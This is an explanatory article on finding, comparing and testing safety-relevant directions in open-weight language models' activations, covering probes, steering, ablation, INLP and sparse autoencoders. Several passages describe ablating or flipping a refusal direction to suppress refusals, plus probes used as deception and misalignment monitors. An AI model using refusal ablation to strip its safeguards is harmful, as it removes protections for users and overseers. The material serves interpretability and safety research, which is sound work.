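# Safety-relevant directions in the activations of open-weight language models: how they are found, compared across checkpoints and tested

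## What is a direction in a language model's activation space?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. To make each prediction, the network turns every token into a long list of numbers, which it revises layer by layer. Researchers call the list for one token at one layer an *activation* and treat it as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. Moving along a *direction* in that space might correspond to a meaningful change, such as a request becoming more harmful or a refusal becoming more likely.

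In most safety testing, testers send a model prompts, grade its answers and infer how it will act elsewhere. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the alternative, mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a network's internal mechanisms relate to its behaviour. Part of the motive is to catch failures that the answers alone may not reveal, such as deception. Directions are among the simplest tools in this field, but drawing conclusions from them is harder.

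### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two parts each. An attention block moves information between tokens, and an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron") processes each token's vector on its own. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described both as working on one running vector per token, the *residual stream*. The model looks up an initial vector for the token, its embedding. Each block then takes the current vector as input and adds its output to it. For token *i* at a given layer, in notation adapted from Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, this gives

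*h*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + Attn(*x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ)

*x*ᵢ(next layer) = *h*ᵢ + MLP(*h*ᵢ)

The attention block uses the vectors of token *i* and every token before it, while the MLP block uses only *h*ᵢ. Each block adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the embedding plus the sum of all block outputs so far. After the last layer, a linear map turns *h*ᵢ into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

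Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, has 28 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers per token. A 100-token prompt therefore yields 2,900 vectors of that length, counting the embeddings. In large models, each vector can contain tens of thousands of numbers.

The individual entries of these vectors are not special. If we rotated the whole space, and rotated the weight matrices that act on it to match, the entries would be entirely different but the model's outputs would be identical. This is why researchers look for meaning along arbitrary directions rather than in individual entries. Inside an MLP block, however, a nonlinear function acts on each entry separately. Those entries are called *neurons*, and a neuron can have a meaning of its own.

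### Open weights and checkpoints

A commercial chatbot returns text but not its activations. To record them, a researcher needs the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Changing an activation also requires interrupting the computation partway through, usually with a hook, a short function that runs when a chosen layer finishes and can overwrite the vector before the next layer uses it. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, ran such experiments on Qwen3-1.7B with 16 gigabytes of memory. Developers can do the same with their closed models, but outsiders depend on families with published weights, such as Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo.

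Published weights also let researchers compare *checkpoints*, the versions of a model that its developers save during training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token over a very large body of text. The result is the *base model*, which continues text but does not yet act as an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the model attempt tasks that a program can check, mostly mathematics and code, and rewards success. Developers skip, repeat and reorder these stages. Once the weights are public, anyone can fine-tune the model further. For example, Chhabra and colleagues studied versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B that others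 had adapted to medicine, law or finance.

### Projection, ablation, steering

Suppose a token's activation is the three-dimensional vector *h* = (3, 1, 2), and someone proposes that the direction *v* = (0, 0.6, 0.8) represents harmfulness. A direction is a vector of length 1, and *v* qualifies because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The *projection* of *h* on *v* is the dot product 3 × 0 + 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.2, which measures how much of the direction the activation contains.

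*Ablation* removes that amount. Subtracting 2.2 times *v* from *h* gives (3, −0.32, 0.24). This vector has zero projection on *v* and is otherwise the same as *h*. If the model still refuses harmful requests after researchers ablate *v* at every layer and token, its refusals did not depend on *v*. *Steering* adds a chosen amount of *v*. Steering *h* by +2 gives (3, 2.2, 3.6) and raises the projection to 4.2.

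The strength of a push is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the activation. Here *h* has length √14, about 3.7, so a push of +2 is roughly half the activation's length. In Kazei's experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, the activations had a mean length of about 1,640, and the pushes that worked ranged from a third of that to nearly twice as much.

*Cosine similarity* compares the directions of two vectors, ignoring their lengths. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For *h* and *v* it is 2.2 / 3.74, or about 0.59, which corresponds to an angle of about 54 degrees.

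In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are usually almost at right angles, unlike in three dimensions. If we rotate the space so that one direction lies along the first axis, the cosine between them is the first entry of the other direction's unit vector. That vector has *d* entries whose squares sum to 1, and none of them is special, so each square averages 1/*d* and a typical cosine has the size 1/√*d*. For *d* = 2,048, this is 0.022. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test bed of artificial activations, uses the same scaling.

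A cosine of 0.3 between two proposed refusal directions is thus more than thirteen times the typical chance value, and very unlikely to be due to chance. Yet it corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees, and only 9 per cent of the squared length of one direction lies along the other. Both descriptions are correct, and papers tend to stress the one that better supports their argument. Kazei derived several candidate directions for one behaviour of Qwen3-1.7B, declining to answer a factual question, and found cosines between 0.09 and 0.64, all above chance but none close to 1.

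A low cosine between two concept directions doesn't by itself show that the model keeps the concepts apart. Some early work took right angles between directions as a sign of such separation, but *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) recounts that later work weakened this evidence by pointing out that random concepts are also nearly orthogonal. The chance level of 1/√*d* is not always the right baseline either, because it assumes that directions are spread evenly over the space. Two directions estimated from the same activations may overlap merely because those activations vary mostly along a few axes.

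### Why a property might be a direction at all

The idea predates transformers. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that in the word vectors of a neural network the step from "man" to "woman" was roughly the step from "king" to "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the general claim its current form. Under the *linear representation hypothesis*, an activation is a sum of features, each of which contributes its own direction multiplied by its strength on that input:

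activation = *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + …

Here *x*₁ is the strength of the first feature and *W*₁ is its direction. The strength may depend on the text in a very complicated way; only the last step, from strengths to activation, is linear.

The main argument for the hypothesis is that linear maps make up most of a network's computation. If a feature lies along a direction, a neuron in the next layer can detect it with one weighted sum, while a feature in some curved arrangement would take several layers to extract. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) gives a different argument, based on training. It proves, for a simplified model of text, that learning next-token probabilities is enough to produce linear structure, whatever the architecture. It also notes that ordinary lengths and angles often correspond to meaning reasonably well, even though the training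 objective does not single them out as the right geometry.

The linear representation hypothesis is false if it is meant to cover every feature. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples, including days of the week and months of the year, which GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange in circles. If the hypothesis covers only some features, it is hard to refute, because a defender can always reply that a failing feature isn't one of them. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) goes further and calls it "not one hypothesis but a family". Lee and colleagues propose stating each claim for one model, one place in the network, one feature and one set of inputs.

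The choice of feature can reverse a result. One of the best-known examples is a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. When researchers used a linear method to read from its activations whether a square held a black or a white stone, they got 62 to 75 per cent right. When they asked instead whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99 per cent. The model did represent the board linearly, but in terms the researchers had not thought to use at first.

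### More features than dimensions

A space of 2,048 dimensions has room for at most 2,048 directions at exact right angles to each other, and a language model surely distinguishes more properties than that. The *superposition* hypothesis holds that models store the additional properties, or features, along directions that are only nearly orthogonal. For any fixed tolerance, the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Because these directions overlap slightly, a feature that is present also registers faintly on the directions of others, which is called interference. The interference is manageable because features are sparse, meaning that any given text involves few of the features a model can represent.

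Elhage and colleagues observed this in a tiny network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four in two opposite pairs, and at 90 per cent it stored all five as a regular pentagon. Levine (2026) calculates the interference in the pentagon in *Math for AI safety*. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so when two neighbouring features are both present at strength 1, the projection onto either direction is 1.31 rather than 1.

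Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, studied how many dimensions a model needs for its features to be read back. If at most *k* of *m* features are present at once, a complicated nonlinear procedure can recover them from about *k* log(*m*/*k*) dimensions, while reading each feature with a single dot product takes roughly *k*² log *m*. With dot products, the number of features can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but doubling *k* about quadruples the dimensions needed.

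Their analysis also shows that the direction along which a model writes a feature can differ from the best direction for reading it. Suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) to the activation and "happy" adds (0.6, 0.8). Projecting onto (1, 0) to detect "cat" would also pick up 0.6 from "happy". Taking the dot product with (1, −0.75) instead gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", but this vector points 37 degrees away from the direction that "cat" adds. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations, tends to find a corrected vector like this one, so steering with the probe's vector adds something other than the feature.

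Researchers have not settled how much superposition real language models contain. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what carries over from their toy networks. The usual evidence is that single neurons respond to unrelated things, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that orthogonal features would also produce such neurons if they were not aligned with the neuron axes. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, traced part of the apparent mixing to spelling. For example, a neuron that responds to both lenders and riversides may be responding to the word "bank". Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, also found evidence that neurons are less mixed than the hypothesis suggests. Most methods for finding safety-relevant directions need only the weaker assumption that the property is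 represented roughly linearly.

### Reading, changing and predicting

The standard score for how well a direction separates two classes is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose three harmful prompts have projections of 2.2, 1.5 and 0.4, and three harmless prompts have projections of 1.0, 0.3 and −0.2. The harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

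AUROC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing papers, but it is a poor guide to how well a detector works in practice. A lie detector that catches 90 per cent of lies and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest answers at some threshold would have an excellent AUROC. If one answer in a thousand is a lie, it still raises about 55 false alarms for every lie it catches.

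A high AUROC supports the claim that one can read a property from a direction. It does not establish that changing the direction changes behaviour, or that the direction's value predicts behaviour in new settings. Each of these three claims needs its own kind of evidence, because one can be true of a direction when the others are false.

Researchers can use a direction to read information from a model's activations. Levine's example is an unfinished sentence that begins "The keys on the table". If the projection of the last token's activation onto the direction exceeds some threshold whenever the subject is plural, researchers can read grammatical number from it. But the same information may be predictable from the words of the prompt alone. Kazei trained a probe to predict, before Qwen3-1.7B had produced a word, whether it would decline a question or answer it wrongly, and the probe reached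 an AUROC of 0.944. A classifier given only the text of the question was 7.4 percentage points less accurate than the probe, and that difference is what the activations contributed.

Testing whether the model uses the direction requires changing its activations. One can steer, ablate, or "patch", which means overwriting part of an activation with its value from a different input. In Levine's example, steering towards the plural should make "are" more likely relative to "is". Sometimes a single direction passes both tests, as Arditi and colleagues found for the refusal of harmful requests in several open chat models. But how well a direction distinguishes classes doesn't always predict how well it steers. Kazei's probe fitted just before the network's final normalization step distinguished the classes as well as one fitted just after it, but steering with the earlier probe had half the effect.

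The results of steering also depend on how behaviour is measured. A push of 0.9 times the activation's length made 97 per cent of wrong answers open like a refusal, typically with "As of", but only 30 per cent of the full answers were refusals. A hard enough push in any direction can disrupt a model, so steering results need to be compared with random pushes of equal length. Kazei's random pushes had no effect on Qwen3-1.7B when they were shorter than the activation.

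For monitoring, the most important claim is that a direction predicts in new settings, because nobody knows in advance what the inputs will look like. Kazei also trained probes to predict whether an answer would be correct and moved them between three sets of factual questions without refitting. The probe for Llama 3.2 3B kept about 81 per cent of its advantage over always guessing the more common class. For Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B, the advantage collapsed. All three sets consisted of short trivia questions in English, so they differed from one another much less than real use differs from a researcher's test prompts.

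A result for one model also does not automatically hold for its successor, which has a different activation space. Most experiments on directions use open-weight models of about 1 to 70 billion parameters, much smaller than frontier models. In Lee and colleagues' table of evidence on linear representations, the open language models range from GPT-2 small to 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama, and the only closed commercial model is Claude 3 Sonnet, from 2024.

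## How is a direction found from labelled examples?

The usual way to find a direction is to give a model two sets of inputs that differ in one property, record its activations on both, and compare them. The labels show which set each input belongs to. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) does this for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness, sycophancy and power-seeking, in four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. It uses the directions to monitor later fine-tuning, but its extraction method is typical.

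### A contrastive extraction, step by step

For each trait, Nghiem and colleagues wrote ten system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. Five instruct the model to show the trait, and five instruct it to do the opposite. For harmlessness, the first five describe a safe and responsible assistant, and the other five describe an assistant with no safety constraints. The researchers combined every system prompt with the same 30 user questions, which gave 150 inputs for each set of five prompts.

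Because both sides use the same questions, subtracting one side's average activation from the other's largely cancels the content of the questions. For example, a question about cooking puts information about cooking into the activations on both sides, whatever the system prompt says. Differences in the wording of the system prompts don't cancel. If the five positive prompts happened to be more polite than the five negative ones, the direction would contain some politeness. Adding more questions wouldn't help, because the 150 activations on each side come from only five independent wordings.

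The next choice is which token's activation to use. Nghiem and colleagues used the last token of the input, after the chat template had added the markers that open the assistant's turn. That token's activation can draw on the whole prompt, and the model is about to produce its first word. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, instead averaged over the tokens of the model's response, comparing responses that showed a trait with responses that did not. Averaging over the response captures the model acting on a trait, not just having read an instruction about it, but it only works if the model complies. When they asked gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, for "evil" answers, it refused, so they had no positive examples and had to use a vector from a fine-tuned variant.

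The calculation itself is short. Let *h̄*⁺ be the mean of the 150 positive activations and *h̄*⁻ the mean of the 150 negative ones. The direction is the *difference in means*, scaled to length 1:

*d* = (*h̄*⁺ − *h̄*⁻) / ‖*h̄*⁺ − *h̄*⁻‖

Some researchers keep the vector unscaled because dividing it by its length discards the distance between the two means, which is a natural unit for steering.

Each layer gives a different candidate direction. Nghiem and colleagues added the candidates from several layers to the residual stream, measured how strongly the generated text changed, and ruled out layers where the text became incoherent. For each model, they chose one layer for all seven traits, after checking that its effect on each trait was close to the strongest. The directions for desirable traits had positive cosines with one another and cosines of −0.20 to −0.45 with the directions for undesirable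 traits.

A direction also needs to be tested on examples that were not used to find it. With 300 activations in a space of 4,096 dimensions, some direction will almost always separate the two sides perfectly, even if the labels are random. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) estimated their directions on one part of the data, picked the best one on a second part and checked the choice on a third.

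The content of the held-out set matters as much as its size. New questions under the same ten system prompts would mostly test whether the direction detects those ten prompts. Kazei drew 784 questions from 21 template files, so near-copies of a question could end up in both the training and held-out sets. Even without such overlap, the direction may track particular words instead of the labelled property, which can inflate the AUROC.

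### Automatic choice of layer and position

Choosing the layer and token by hand takes a lot of work, and choosing them by the model's answers requires a way to recognise the behaviour. Arditi and colleagues detected refusals automatically by checking whether the answer's first token was a typical refusal opening, such as "I" or "As". This check can wrongly count "I can do that!" as a refusal and miss a real one such as "Here's why I cannot help".

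Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIC*, select a direction without looking at the output. They compute a difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts at every layer and at each of the last five tokens before the answer, so a model with 32 layers yields 160 candidates. They then try each candidate in two ways, adding it while the model processes harmless prompts and ablating it while the model processes harmful ones. A good refusal direction should make the harmless prompts look harmful to the later layers, and the harmful prompts look harmless. The score is therefore the sum of two cosine similarities:

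cos(harmless with the direction added, harmful) + cos(harmful with the direction ablated, harmless)

Each term in the score compares mean activations, using only the 10% of layers where harmful and harmless prompts differ most. Siu and colleagues exclude candidate directions that come from late layers or disturb the model's predictions on harmless prompts, then keep the remaining candidate with the highest score.

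COSMIC used 180 training and 100 validation prompts of each kind and tested the steered models on 512 more. Across eight chat models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, its directions steered about as well as those from the older procedure. It also found usable directions in models manipulated to refuse everything, where the outputs don't help identify a direction. A high score shows only that the activations became similar to those of the other class, so the final test still has to check what the model writes.

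### Mean difference, whitening and probes

The difference in means ignores how widely the examples of each class scatter. Write *μ*₁ and *μ*₀ for the mean activations of the positive and negative class, and Σ for the *within-class covariance*, a matrix that records how much examples of the same class vary along each axis and how those variations go together. The *whitened* direction corrects for this scatter:

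*w* = Σ⁻¹(*μ*₁ − *μ*₀)

If the axes vary independently, multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides each entry of the mean difference by the variance along that axis. An axis with high variance therefore gets less weight, even if the class means differ a lot along it. The resulting vector is called Fisher's linear discriminant. When both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, projecting activations onto this vector gives a score with the highest possible AUROC.

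A *logistic probe* reaches a similar vector by training. It assigns each activation *h* a probability of belonging to the positive class,

*p*(*h*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*·*h* + *b*))),

and training adjusts *w* and *b* to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which for labels *y* of 1 or 0 is

−Σᵢ [*y*ᵢ log *p*(*h*ᵢ) + (1 − *y*ᵢ) log(1 − *p*(*h*ᵢ))].

The Σᵢ here is a sum over examples, not the covariance. When the classes are normally distributed with a shared covariance and there is plenty of data, the trained *w* points along the whitened direction. Researchers often reuse *w* for steering. For example, *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) trains such a probe on 50 positive and 50 negative texts and adds its weight vector to the activations.

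The mean difference and the whitened direction can point in very different directions, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose the mean difference is (2, 1), and examples within each class have variance 4 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second. The whitened direction is then (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4). The cosine between the two is 5 / (2.24 × 4.03), or about 0.55, which is an angle of about 56 degrees.

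For normal classes, the AUROC of any direction *w* is

AUROC = Φ( *w*·(*μ*₁ − *μ*₀) / √(2 *w*ᵀΣ*w*) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The numerator is the gap between the two classes' average scores. The denominator is the spread of the difference between one random example from each class, hence the 2.

| Direction | Gap in average score | Within-class variance of score | AUROC |
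|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference (2, 1) | 5 | 16.25 | Φ(0.88) ≈ 0.81 |
| Whitened (0.5, 4) | 5 | 5 | Φ(1.58) ≈ 0.94 |

The whitened direction, (0.5, 4), is clearly the better detector. It points almost entirely along the second axis, while the step from the average negative example to the average positive one is (2, 1), mostly along the first. Multiplying (0.5, 4) by Σ gives (2, 1), so either vector can be computed from the other once the covariance is known. The whitened direction is suited to reading and the difference in averages to writing, like the two directions for "cat" in the earlier example of superposition.

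In a real model, Σ is hard to estimate. For 4,096 dimensions it has more than 8 million distinct entries, and if there are fewer examples than dimensions it has no inverse. Kazei got round this by reducing the activations to their 16 directions of greatest variation before fitting a probe. Sadeghi and Becker instead added a constant *λ* to the variance along every axis:

*w*(*λ*) ∝ (Σ + *λI*)⁻¹(*μ*₁ − *μ*₀)

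Here *I* is the identity matrix. When *λ* is very large, *λI* dominates Σ and the result is the plain mean difference. Lowering *λ* strengthens the correction. One can therefore vary *λ* to move continuously between the two methods and test which values work best for detection and which for steering.

### When the methods disagree

Kazei's experiment on Qwen3-1.7B resembles the two-dimensional case. The probe and the mean difference for separating refusals of factual questions from wrong answers had a cosine of 0.46, an angle of 63 degrees. The mean difference had 96 per cent of its length in the plane where the activations varied most, and the probe had 47 per cent. The probe was close to the whitened difference.

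Kazei also passed both vectors through the model's output layer to see which words each promotes. The probe's top ten were all forms of "as", the usual first word of this model's refusals. The mean difference mixed "as" with words like "current" and "present", and the latter dominated when Kazei compared refusals only with wrong answers about events after the model's training cutoff. Kazei concludes that the mean difference includes content about the topic and about what is current, while the probe mainly captures how a refusal opens and sounds. A mean difference picks up anything that differs on average between the classes.

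Steering gave a different ranking from detection. Kazei took 201 questions that the model had answered wrongly, pushed their activations near the end of the network, and counted how often the first word became a typical refusal opening. Pushing along the probe by 0.3 times the activation's length produced a refusal opening for 35 per cent of the questions. A third vector, which Kazei optimised directly to produce refusal openings, reached 100 per cent at the same strength. Its cosine was only 0.22 with the probe and 0.25 with the mean difference. Kazei groups the mean difference with the probes, as directions estimated from labelled activations. As a group, these needed harder pushes than directions tied to the output vocabulary, however well they separated the classes. That ordering may be specific to steering just before the output layer, where the model has little left to do but choose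 the first word.

Sadeghi and Becker steered in the middle of the network, where later layers still have to process the change. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, using true and false answers to trick questions for one property and positive and negative reviews for the other. For a fair comparison, they set the strength of each direction so that all of them changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same small amount. The best detectors lay at the whitened end of the path, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. The best steering directions lay nearer the mean difference in all six combinations of model and property. When they repeated the comparison at ten depths, this ordering held in 59 of 60 cases.

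The choice matters more for steering some properties than others. For truthfulness, a direction close to the best detector moved the model's preference for the true answer only 21 to 64 per cent as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between them steered 27 to 56 per cent better. But most of that gain came from computing the directions on different texts from the ones steered. When Sadeghi and Becker matched the texts, the gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen.

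The proposed explanation for the general pattern is that, to a first approximation, only the part of a push that lies along the mean difference changes the behaviour. The best detectors had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, so most of each push would have had no effect on it, and the limit on side effects allowed pushes only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard as those along the mean difference. For truthfulness, this predicts 33 per cent of the mean difference's effect in both Qwen and Gemma. The measured figures were 25 per cent in Qwen and 64 per cent in Gemma. Gemma's mean difference contains a large component that neither detects nor steers, so the mean difference is not always a clean representation of the property either.

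*Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for the mean difference. Suppose later layers score the property by taking the dot product of the activation with an unknown weight vector *r*, and positive examples score higher on average than negative ones. Then *r*·(*μ*₁ − *μ*₀) is positive, so adding the mean difference always raises the score. No other direction has this guarantee. In the two-dimensional case, *r* = (1, −1) scores positive examples higher by 2 − 1 = 1, but adding the whitened direction (0.5, 4) changes the score by −3.5. This makes the mean difference the safest choice when nothing else is known about *r*, though another direction may be more effective for the *r* that a particular model uses. Kazei's optimised vector shows how much better a direction can do when the target is known.

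*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes two other common methods, which use the labels more loosely. One subtracts the activations of a single pair of prompts. The other takes the first principal component of many such differences, which is the direction along which they vary most, though this need not be the direction that matters. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) reproduces scores from Gurgurov and colleagues, who steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into answering in each of 32 languages. On a scale of 0 to 100 that rewards both the right language and a relevant answer, the difference in means scored 84.5, a linear probe 48.6, the whitened discriminant 23.6 and the principal component 15.1. These scores are for complete pipelines on one model, and the language of an answer is unusually easy to steer, but the ranking agrees with Sadeghi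 and Becker's.

### Removing a property by repeated projection

A model may encode a property along several directions, so removing one may leave enough for another classifier to find. *Iterative nullspace projection* (INLP) repeats the removal. One trains a linear classifier with weight vector *w* to predict the label, projects the activations onto the space at right angles to *w*, and trains a new classifier on the result. Each round multiplies the activations by

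*P* = *I* − *ww*ᵀ / (*w*ᵀ*w*),

which sets their projection on *w* to zero. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) uses the standard stopping rule, which ends the procedure when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the more common class. The product of all the projections then removes the whole set of directions at once.

In the two-dimensional case, INLP's first classifier would find (0.5, 4). Projecting it out leaves the direction (4, −0.5), along which the classes still have an AUROC of about 0.75, so INLP needs a second round and removes both dimensions. Ablating the mean difference (2, 1) would have been enough, because it leaves the two classes with equal means, and no linear score then does better than chance on average. The best detector is therefore a poor choice for removal, and a procedure that removes a series of good detectors may delete more dimensions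 than necessary.

Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *Refusal Beyond a Single Direction*, compared INLP with the difference in means for controlling refusal in five open-weight chat models. They used the INLP directions in two ways. Nullspace projection deletes the activation's components along them, and counterfactual flipping moves the activation to the opposite side of the INLP classifiers' boundaries. They found that flipping suppressed refusals about as well as ablating the single difference-in-means direction, while nullspace projection was consistently weaker.

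### Why the recovered vector need not be unique

In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue that there are normally very different vectors that steer a model equally well. For example, if a model's later layers use only the first two numbers of a three-dimensional activation, steering with (1, 0, 0) and with (1, 0, 5) gives identical outputs, though the vectors are 79 degrees apart. It is then hard to maintain that either vector is *the* representation of the property.

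The general argument uses the *Jacobian* *J*, a matrix that records how much each output score changes when each entry of the activation changes slightly. For a small push of strength *α* along *v*,

output(*h* + *αv*) ≈ output(*h*) + *αJv*.

If a nonzero vector *v*₀ satisfies *Jv*₀ = 0, then *J*(*v* + *v*₀) = *Jv*, and steering with *v* + *v*₀ has the same effect as steering with *v*. The same holds if we add any multiple of *v*₀ instead, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent to *v*.

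Venkatesh and Kurapath list three assumptions: the network is smooth enough for this approximation, the prompts are varied enough to reveal the property, and steering has some effect on the output. The proof's weak point is that it also needs a nonzero *v*₀ with *Jv*₀ = 0. Such a vector is not guaranteed to exist, because a model has many more output scores than activation entries. The Jacobian also changes from prompt to prompt, so the two steering vectors are equivalent everywhere only if the same *v*₀ works for every prompt. As evidence, Venkatesh and Kurapath report that activations from 200 prompts varied appreciably along only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B. This measures the spread of the activations rather than the Jacobian, and they acknowledge that they did not show the two to be the same. Also, with one activation per prompt, activations from 200 prompts cannot vary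 along more than 199 dimensions in any model.

The experiments support a milder claim, that adding a perpendicular vector changes the model's predictions but has little effect on the trait the classifier measures. They used mean-difference vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Adding a random vector at right angles to these changed the trait scores of the generated texts by only about 0.12 standard deviations on average. In Qwen, however, adding a perpendicular vector of equal length moved the next-token scores about as far as the original steering had (40.9 against 43.7 for formality, and 118.2 against 113.1 for truthfulness).

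In another test they compared each mean difference with the first principal component of the activations. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the resulting trait scores differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. The scores could be this close because the two vectors have the same effect even when they point in partly opposite directions, or because neither vector moved the trait much. When they tried different kinds of prompts, the difference in scores for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7 standard deviations on the original kind, which they attributed to noisy classifiers.

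The claim that infinitely many vectors have exactly the same effect holds for a linear approximation, under conditions nobody has verified in these models. It is easier to accept the practical result that a vector that successfully steers a trait may not be the only one that can, because a trait score reduces thousands of output numbers to one.

Extra constraints could restore uniqueness. The simplest is to take the shortest of all equivalent vectors. There is always exactly one, but which one depends on how length is measured. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest three other constraints, but tested none of them: requiring that the property vary independently of other properties, that its vector combine only a few elements, or that the same vector work across deliberately different sets of prompts. The difference in means also gives one vector for any given set of examples, but its uniqueness comes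 from the formula and the choice of examples. Changing the ten system prompts would change the vector.

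## How are activations decomposed without labels?

Labelled examples can only be used to find directions for properties that somebody has thought to label. This is a serious limitation in safety work, where the worrying property may be one that nobody has named. Unsupervised methods instead look for structure in a model's activations on a large body of ordinary text. They return hundreds or thousands of directions without names, so someone still has to work out what each one means.

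### Principal component analysis

The oldest of these methods is *principal component analysis* (PCA). It subtracts the average activation and finds the direction along which the resulting vectors vary most. It then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the previous ones, until no dimensions remain. These directions, called principal components, are the eigenvectors of the activations' covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its component. PCA needs no training. Kazei's 16 directions of greatest variation were principal components. Researchers also apply PCA to sets of vectors other than activations, such as one vector for each role a model can play.

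PCA's components are always at right angles to each other, so PCA cannot recover both of two features that meet at any other angle. In the earlier example, "cat" adds (1, 0) to an activation and "happy" adds (0.6, 0.8), and these directions are 53 degrees apart. If the two features occur equally often and independently, the first principal component is (0.89, 0.45), halfway between them, and the second is (0.45, −0.89), along their difference. PCA also cannot return more components than there are dimensions, whereas models store more features than dimensions according to the superposition hypothesis.

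Ranking by variance also places rare features late. A feature that adds strength *a* in a fraction *p* of all tokens contributes a variance of *a*²*p*(1 − *p*), so a feature present in one token in a thousand contributes about 1/250 of the variance of an equally strong feature present in half of them. A direction for deceptive answers could therefore come very late in the ranking, however much it affects behaviour. In the two-dimensional example from the discussion of probes, the best detector lay almost entirely along the axis with the smaller variance, which PCA would rank last.

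### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) drops the right angles and allows many more directions than dimensions. It is a small neural network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries of a long list of directions, called a dictionary. The *encoder* estimates how strongly each direction is present in an activation *x*:

*z* = *f*(*W*ₑₙ꜀*x* + *b*ₑₙ꜀)

Each row of *W*ₑₙ꜀ reads one feature with a dot product, *b*ₑₙ꜀ shifts the results, and *f* sets negative or weak values to zero. The *decoder* then adds up the directions, each multiplied by its strength:

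*x̂* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*

The *d*ⱼ are the learned directions. Because the encoder and decoder have separate weights, an SAE can detect a feature with one vector and reconstruct it with another. This helps when features overlap.

With more directions than dimensions, there are endlessly many ways to rebuild the same activation. Training therefore has to favour combinations with few parts. The traditional loss does this with a penalty on the strengths:

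loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and *λ* sets how much error the SAE should accept in return for sparsity.

Suppose an SAE for two-dimensional activations has three directions, "cat" (1, 0), "happy" (0.6, 0.8) and "legal" (−0.8, 0.6). Its encoder reads them with (1, −0.75), (0, 1.25) and (−0.8, 0.6), and all shifts are zero. For the activation (2.2, 1.6), the three dot products are 1, 2 and −0.8. The function *f* turns the negative value into 0, and the decoder returns

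1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (2.2, 1.6),

which is a perfect reconstruction. But it is not quite the best one under the penalty. With *λ* = 0.32, its loss is 0.32 × 3 = 0.96. Strengths of 0.9 and 1.9 would give (2.04, 1.52), with a squared error of 0.032 and a total loss of 0.928. The penalty thus teaches the SAE to understate strengths.

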